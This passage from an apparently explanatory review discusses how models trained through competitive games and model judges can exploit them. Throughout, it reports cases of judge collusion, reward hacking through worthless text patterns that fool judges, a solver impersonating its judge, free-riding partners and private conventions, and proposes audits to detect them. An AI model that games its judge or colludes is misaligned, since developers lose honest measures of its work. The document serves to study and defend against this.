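A judge earns nothing by accepting everything, which is the easiest way to collude. But as the last row shows, a judge that calls every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right still earns as much as an honest one. Chen and colleagues deal with this by assuming the judges start out truthful and keeping them close to that starting point.

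Three 7-billion-parameter judges adjusted their verdicts in this way, with no change to their weights. Their majority vote scored 87.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, against 78.0% for the best competing method, and 70.7% against 60.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote scored 22.5%, better than the other methods but worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

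The guarantee assumes that the problems are similar, that each judge treats them all the same way, and that the judges' opinions are independent given the truth. Chen and colleagues argue that separate models meet the last condition because each reads the answers on its own. But judges can work separately and still share a blind spot, as Zhou's panel did. "Truthful" also means only that a judge reports its own opinion. Two judges that sincerely accept every confident answer and reject every hesitant one would earn the full reward in the table's first row, whether or not the confident answers were right.

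## Tests that tell better reasoning from exploitation

Two judges that agree may both be wrong, and two models that keep raising each other's reward may only be learning each other's habits. Scores from the training game can't distinguish these cases from real improvement, so the evidence has to come from new problems, new rivals, altered drafts, or an answer key that is never used in training.

| Test | What it rules out | Cost | Answer key |
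|---|---|---|---|
| Solo accuracy on new problems | Gains that depend on a rival's draft, a lenient judge or memory | One answer per test problem | Yes |
| Random-reward control | Gains that would have come whatever the reward was | An extra training run for every ordinary one | Only to measure the result |
| Fresh rivals of equal strength | Wins that depend on one rival's habits | Finding or training several rivals | Not if the rules name the winner |
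| Cross-play between runs and checkpoints | Private conventions, free-riding, cycling through strategies | Several complete training runs | Depends on the game |
| Hidden, swapped or corrupted drafts | Copying, and skill that works on only one drafter | More test answers, but no training | Yes |
| Hidden answer-key audit | A judge whose verdicts drift away from the truth | A few hundred checked answers | Yes, a small one |
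| Held-out commit-first judge | The same drift, where no key exists | One extra solution per answer | No |
| Reading transcripts | Tricks that nobody thought to measure | Hours of a skilled reader's time | No, but it helps |

### Problems the model has not seen

A model's solo accuracy does not depend on a rival's draft or a judge's leniency, but memorized test problems can still affect it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes a test on MATH-500. When given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. A model that can complete a problem from memory may also remember its answer. Problems written after the model's training cutoff or generated by a program are safer for testing.

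### Rewards from a coin toss

Solo accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to what the reward measures. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but scored each answer 1 or 0 by coin toss instead of checking it against the answer key. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with the real key. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1 points.

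Shao and colleagues trace part of the gain to the model's habit of writing solutions as Python code, although it cannot run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% after training with uninformative rewards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others, so reinforcing the model's most common habit was enough to raise its score. The same rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models' training data, rewards based on the correct answers were clearly best, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

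Researchers disagree about why random rewards can improve a model's scores. *Checking the Checkers* lists three explanations: a part of GRPO that favours what the model already tends to do, test problems in the training data, and the strength of the starting model. Memorised test problems cannot fully explain the gains, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. They also trained two versions of OLMo-2 with correct rewards. Both versions started at 3.5% accuracy, but the best run reached 8.5% for one and 55% for the other. A control run therefore has to start from exactly the same model as the run it is compared with.

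The control for a training game replaces the rival's verdict or result with a random reward, given as often as the game rewards the model. Only the gain beyond the control's can be evidence that the game helped. If the two gains are equal, the model may really have improved, but the rival did not cause it.

In the SPIRAL experiments, Liu and colleagues came close to a random-reward control by training a model against an opponent that moved at random. Training collapsed, so rewards unrelated to good play do not explain the gains from self-play. Beliaev ran no random-reward control for Agon. GRPO started from the same model as Agon and would have shared any benefit from random rewards, so Agon's lead over GRPO is safer evidence than Agon's total rise from 23% to 61%.

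### Fresh rivals

A win rate depends on the opponent as much as on the player. During self-play, Liu and colleagues' model played against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier, winning 52.3% of games at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. Its reasoning scores improved during this training, but its win rate stayed near 50% because the opponent improved too.

The test for exploitation uses rivals that took no part in the training and are as strong as the training rival. An exploiter will beat weaker rivals anyway, and even a model that has learned to reason better may lose to stronger ones. One way to match their strength is to pick rivals that the untrained model beats as often as it beat the training rival.

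Results from Pig Dice, a game about when to stop rolling, show why the opponent's strength matters. Liu and colleagues trained three models, each on a single other game (tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker or negotiation). Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the tic-tac-toe, poker and negotiation models won 97.6%, 98.8% and 98.6% of their Pig Dice games. Against one another, they won 56.7%, 91.7% and 1.1%. Gemini was too weak at Pig Dice for its games to show these differences.

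Fresh rivals should also come from different model families, because the ring attack on KataGo worked against several programs that had learned in similar ways. A harder test is to freeze the trained model and train a new opponent to beat it, as researchers did with KataGo. This finds weaknesses that no existing rival exploits, but it requires a separate training run.

### Cross-play between separate runs

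Cross-play tests a model with partners, rivals or checkpoints other than those it trained with. Lanctot and colleagues turned it into a number they call joint-policy correlation. They run the same experiment several times, changing only the random seed, and each run produces two players. They then fill in a grid in which each cell holds the total reward when player 1 from one run meets player 2 from another. Cells on the diagonal pair players that trained together, and all the others pair strangers. The loss is

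(D − O) / D

where D is the average on the diagonal and O the average off it.

In laser tag, each of two agents in a small maze scores a point when it tags the other with a beam of light. On one map, players averaged 30.44 points against opponents they had trained with and 20.03 against opponents they had not, a loss of 34.2%. On a larger map where the agents saw less of their surroundings, the loss was 71.7%. In a game of collecting apples, the loss was 0.3%, presumably because the agents had no need to coordinate.

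The measure suits Agon because each pair of models produces a joint accuracy. Five training runs would give five original pairs and 20 mixed pairs, each mixed pair having a drafter from one run and a challenger from another. If the original pairs averaged 60% and the mixed pairs 45%, a quarter of the original pairs' accuracy would depend on the two models having trained together. The measure can't be used this way in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because the total reward is then the same for every pair.

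Cross-play can also expose a model that lets its partner do the work. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents in a simple cooking game that penalized them for moving. Standard training always produced one agent that worked and one that stayed out of the way. Each pair scored well together, but when agents from different pairs played together, sometimes both were idle and they scored badly.

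Qu and colleagues trained pairs of language models to solve school-level mathematics problems by discussing them for three rounds. In their alternative to standard training, each model practises with a worse version of its partner so that it cannot rely on the partner too much. When they paired a 0.6-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter one that it had not trained with, both models were right on 71.1% of problems after standard training and 84.8% after the alternative. They think the improvement came mainly from better collaboration rather than better individual reasoning, so testing models with unfamiliar partners, known as cross-play, cannot replace testing each model's accuracy alone.

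A poor cross-play score may have a harmless explanation. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal. The pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses right and loses 10 if he guesses wrong.

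Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean a cat, so it coordinated well with itself. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light to mean a dog. Players with these opposite conventions lose 10 points every time they are paired, although neither convention is better. Relying on the light is still a lapse in reasoning, because a player who cannot know its partner's convention should remove the wall and take a certain 5 points. Qwen3-14B did this, while several larger models did not. When mixed pairs do badly, researchers therefore need to read the games to tell whether private conventions or free-riding caused the losses.

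Cross-play between checkpoints of a single run detects the rock-paper-scissors cycling described earlier. In a full cycle, each version beats the one before it, but the fourth loses to the second and ties with the first. A player that is improving should beat all its earlier versions, not only the previous one.

### Changing the draft

In Agon, hiding the draft from the challenger would measure its solo accuracy without any further training. Beliaev reported solo accuracy for the drafter but not for the challenger, although each adapter had practised both roles.

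Replacing the rival's drafts with another model's shows whether the challenger has learned to correct mistakes in general or only its rival's. Right and wrong drafts need separate counts, because a better drafter raises the pair's accuracy whatever the challenger does. Agon's challenger corrected at least 28% of its rival's wrong drafts. If it corrected only 10% of the other model's wrong drafts of similar quality, most of that skill would come from exploiting its rival's blind spots. This test needs more problems than Beliaev's 300, which would contain only about 160 wrong drafts and give the 28% a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

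In the last version, researchers take a correct draft, change one step and carry the error through to the end. A challenger that repeats the wrong result is copying the draft. But planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones, so doing well on them is weaker evidence than doing well on another model's own mistakes.

### Auditing the judge

When a model's judgement supplies the reward, a small answer key is enough to check its verdicts, as long as training never uses the key. Zhou tracked the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth this way, and Kenton and colleagues checked their judge's verdicts throughout training. If a judge rarely rejects right answers, 200 checked answers are enough to measure a gap of 10 points to within about 4 points.

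If developers use the audit to choose which checkpoint to keep, the answer key has influenced the result, so the final test needs different problems. The audited problems should also resemble the ones that have no key, which is hard to guarantee when developers are using a judge precisely because nobody can check the work.

When there is no answer key, the audit can use a judge that played no part in training and that commits to its own answer before seeing the models' answers. This works only on problems that the judge can mostly solve itself.

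Reading transcripts catches tricks that none of these numbers was designed to detect, such as the solver that impersonated its judge. If a trick appears in a share q of transcripts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n of them is

1 − (1 − q)^n

A reader needs 59 random transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing the trick at least once if it appears in 5% of them, and 299 if it appears in 1%. The reader also has to recognise it, and a neatly written solution with an arithmetic error may fool a person as easily as it fooled the judge.

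### Finding the flaw before training

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (November 2026) describes an audit that takes place before training starts. Training reinforces a flaw only if the model sometimes produces the text that triggers it and the judge accepts that text. The paper multiplies the two rates to get a pattern's exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

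Suppose a model writes 256 answers per step. One pattern appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time, so it earns reward in about 3.1 answers per step. Another appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time, so it earns reward in about 2.3. The first pattern should take over first, although the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

The researchers tested 14 patterns of worthless text, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". They submitted each pattern to the judges as the answer to 471 problems. Some judges accepted such text even though they saw the correct answer to each problem. The researchers also counted the patterns in 4,000 answers sampled from the starting model.

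The untrained model, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers. The researchers therefore planted them by fine-tuning the model on examples, varying the share that contained the patterns. In most runs, that share was about a quarter.

A pattern took over in 12 of the 36 GRPO runs that followed, and in all 12 the first pattern to take over was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone was enough to identify that pattern in 6 of the 12 runs, and the model's own rate of producing it was enough in 2.

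In runs with the first four judges, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over. This threshold correctly predicted whether a pattern would take over in eight of nine runs with three other judges, which the researchers had set aside. A pattern took over in five of the nine runs, and exposure correctly identified which pattern took over first in all five.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether it would be exploited. On hard problems, one judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs, while another with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in one. Patterns that fooled the judge took over only on hard problems. Few answers to these problems earn any reward, so GRPO gives an accepted trick about 2.6 times the advantage it gets on easy problems. Blocking the winning pattern delayed the takeover by only 10 to 20 steps before another pattern replaced it.

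The audits took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, out of about 242 for the whole study. The evidence comes from one small model and planted patterns that the researchers already knew. The method would be hard to apply to Zhou's plausible but wrong solutions, because nobody can list them in advance. If the judge is a rival that is also learning, its acceptance rates will change, so researchers would have to repeat the audit during training.

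### An invented audit

The figures in this example are invented. Four models each start with a solo accuracy of 40%. Each trains against one fixed rival in a game whose rules determine the winner. Before training, each model wins half its games against that rival and half its games against a set of fresh opponents. After training, each attempts 1,500 new problems and plays 1,000 games against its training rival and 1,000 against fresh opponents. The margins of error are about 2.5 points for solo accuracy and 3 points for win rates.

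| Model | Solo accuracy after training | Wins against the training rival | Wins against fresh rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41% | 70% | 51% |
| B | 55% | 70% | 68% |
| C | 48% | 70% | 58% |
| D | 41% | 70% | 68% |

Model A learned to exploit its rival. Its solo accuracy rose by less than the margin of error, and it lost nearly all of its extra wins against new rivals. A developer who saw only the 70% result could not have told it apart from the other three models.

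Model B reasons better. A 15-point gain is far too large to be chance, and the 2-point drop against fresh rivals is within the noise. The audit does not show that competition caused the gain. To test that, the developer would need a random-reward run and an ordinary run with an answer key, both from the same starting model.

Model C both reasoned better and exploited its rival. Its solo accuracy rose by 8 points. Its win rate rose by 20 points against its training rival but only 8 against fresh rivals. Testing earlier checkpoints could show when the exploitation began. If solo accuracy stopped rising halfway through training while wins against the training rival kept climbing, the model mostly learned about its rival in the second half. The developer could then return to the halfway checkpoint and continue training against more varied opponents.

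Model D is the hardest to interpret. It may have learned a skill that matters only in this game, such as when to bet, or it may be exploiting a weakness that the fresh rivals share with the training rival, as the ring attack did in Go. Testing it against opponents from other model families and reading its games could distinguish the two. Neither explanation would show that the game made the model a better reasoner in general.

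### How many problems and how many runs

For a model that solves a share p of n test problems, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Near 50% accuracy, this gives the 5.5-point margin on Agon's 300 problems. To tell two models with accuracies p and q apart, each needs about

7.84 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)²

problems. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Telling 46% from 61%, the gap between Agon's cooperative and competitive pairs, takes about 170 problems per model, so Beliaev's 300 were enough. Telling 46% from 51% takes about 1,560, and telling 40% from 41% takes about 38,000.

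The formula assumes that each model gets its own set of problems. Giving both the same problems is more efficient, because problems that both solve or both fail don't help show which model is better. If 30% of the problems are solved by exactly one of the models, about 930 shared problems are enough to distinguish 46% accuracy from 51%.

More test problems cannot replace more training runs. A thousand problems can show that one trained model beats another, but a second run of the same method might produce a quite different model. Mao and colleagues trained one version of OLMo-2 with random rewards 16 times from a starting accuracy of 13.5%. The average gain was 4.5 points, but one run finished at 80.0%, which on its own would have made the method look extraordinary.

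The number of runs needed depends on how much they vary. If the results of a method typically spread by s points (one standard deviation), detecting a difference of d points takes about

15.7 × s² / d²

runs of each method. A spread of 4 points and a difference of 5 would require about ten. The three SPIRAL runs spread by only about half a point, so a few runs may be enough for some methods, but researchers cannot know the spread until they have repeated the training.

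### The experiment that Agon still needs

Agon's main open questions are whether competition improves the models' own reasoning, and whether different blind spots matter. Beliaev leaves to future work both a separate hidden draft for each solution and pairs from different families. A fuller experiment would compare seven versions:

| Version | What it would show |
|---|---|
| GRPO with the same number of solutions | The baseline |
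| Cooperative pair | What exchanging drafts achieves without the bonus |
| Agon | The full method |
| Agon with a separate hidden draft for each solution | What the bonus achieves without an exchange |
| Agon with drafts from a frozen model | Whether the rival has to improve |
| Agon with coin-toss rewards | What training achieves without information |
| Agon with two model families | Whether different blind spots help |

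Measuring the solo accuracy of the cooperative pair's drafter would be the most informative test and also the easiest, since Beliaev has already trained the pair. If the drafter matched the 46% of Agon's drafter, competition would have added nothing to solo accuracy. If it matched GRPO's 30%, the whole 16-point gap between Agon and GRPO would depend on the bonus. A set of 300 problems is enough to distinguish the two outcomes.

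The version with hidden drafts will probably match GRPO. A challenger that cannot see a draft is equally likely to succeed whether the draft is right or wrong. If 46% of drafts are right, a correct solution earns 2 points 46% of the time and 3 points 54% of the time, or 2.54 on average. This scales the average reward for every correct solution by the same factor, and GRPO removes most of that scaling when it divides by the standard deviation. The differing bonuses would mainly add noise. A match would mean the bonus has an effect only when the challenger can see the draft, while a clear win over GRPO would mean this arithmetic misses something about how competition works.

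The frozen drafts would show whether the gain comes from competition or, as Beliaev also suggests, only from giving more weight to hard cases.

The two models from different families should have similar solo accuracy and rarely give the same wrong answer. Training them would need more computing resources, since they could not share a base as Agon's adapters do. A fair comparison would therefore also include two full models from one family. If the mixed pair did no better than that pair, Agon's gains would not depend on the models having different blind spots.

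The researchers would train each of the seven versions five times, for 35 runs in all. Each trained model would then attempt about 1,560 new problems alone and with its partner, and the researchers would also pair drafters with challengers from other runs. They would use a separate set of problems to choose which model drafts, so that the choice could not inflate the final score.
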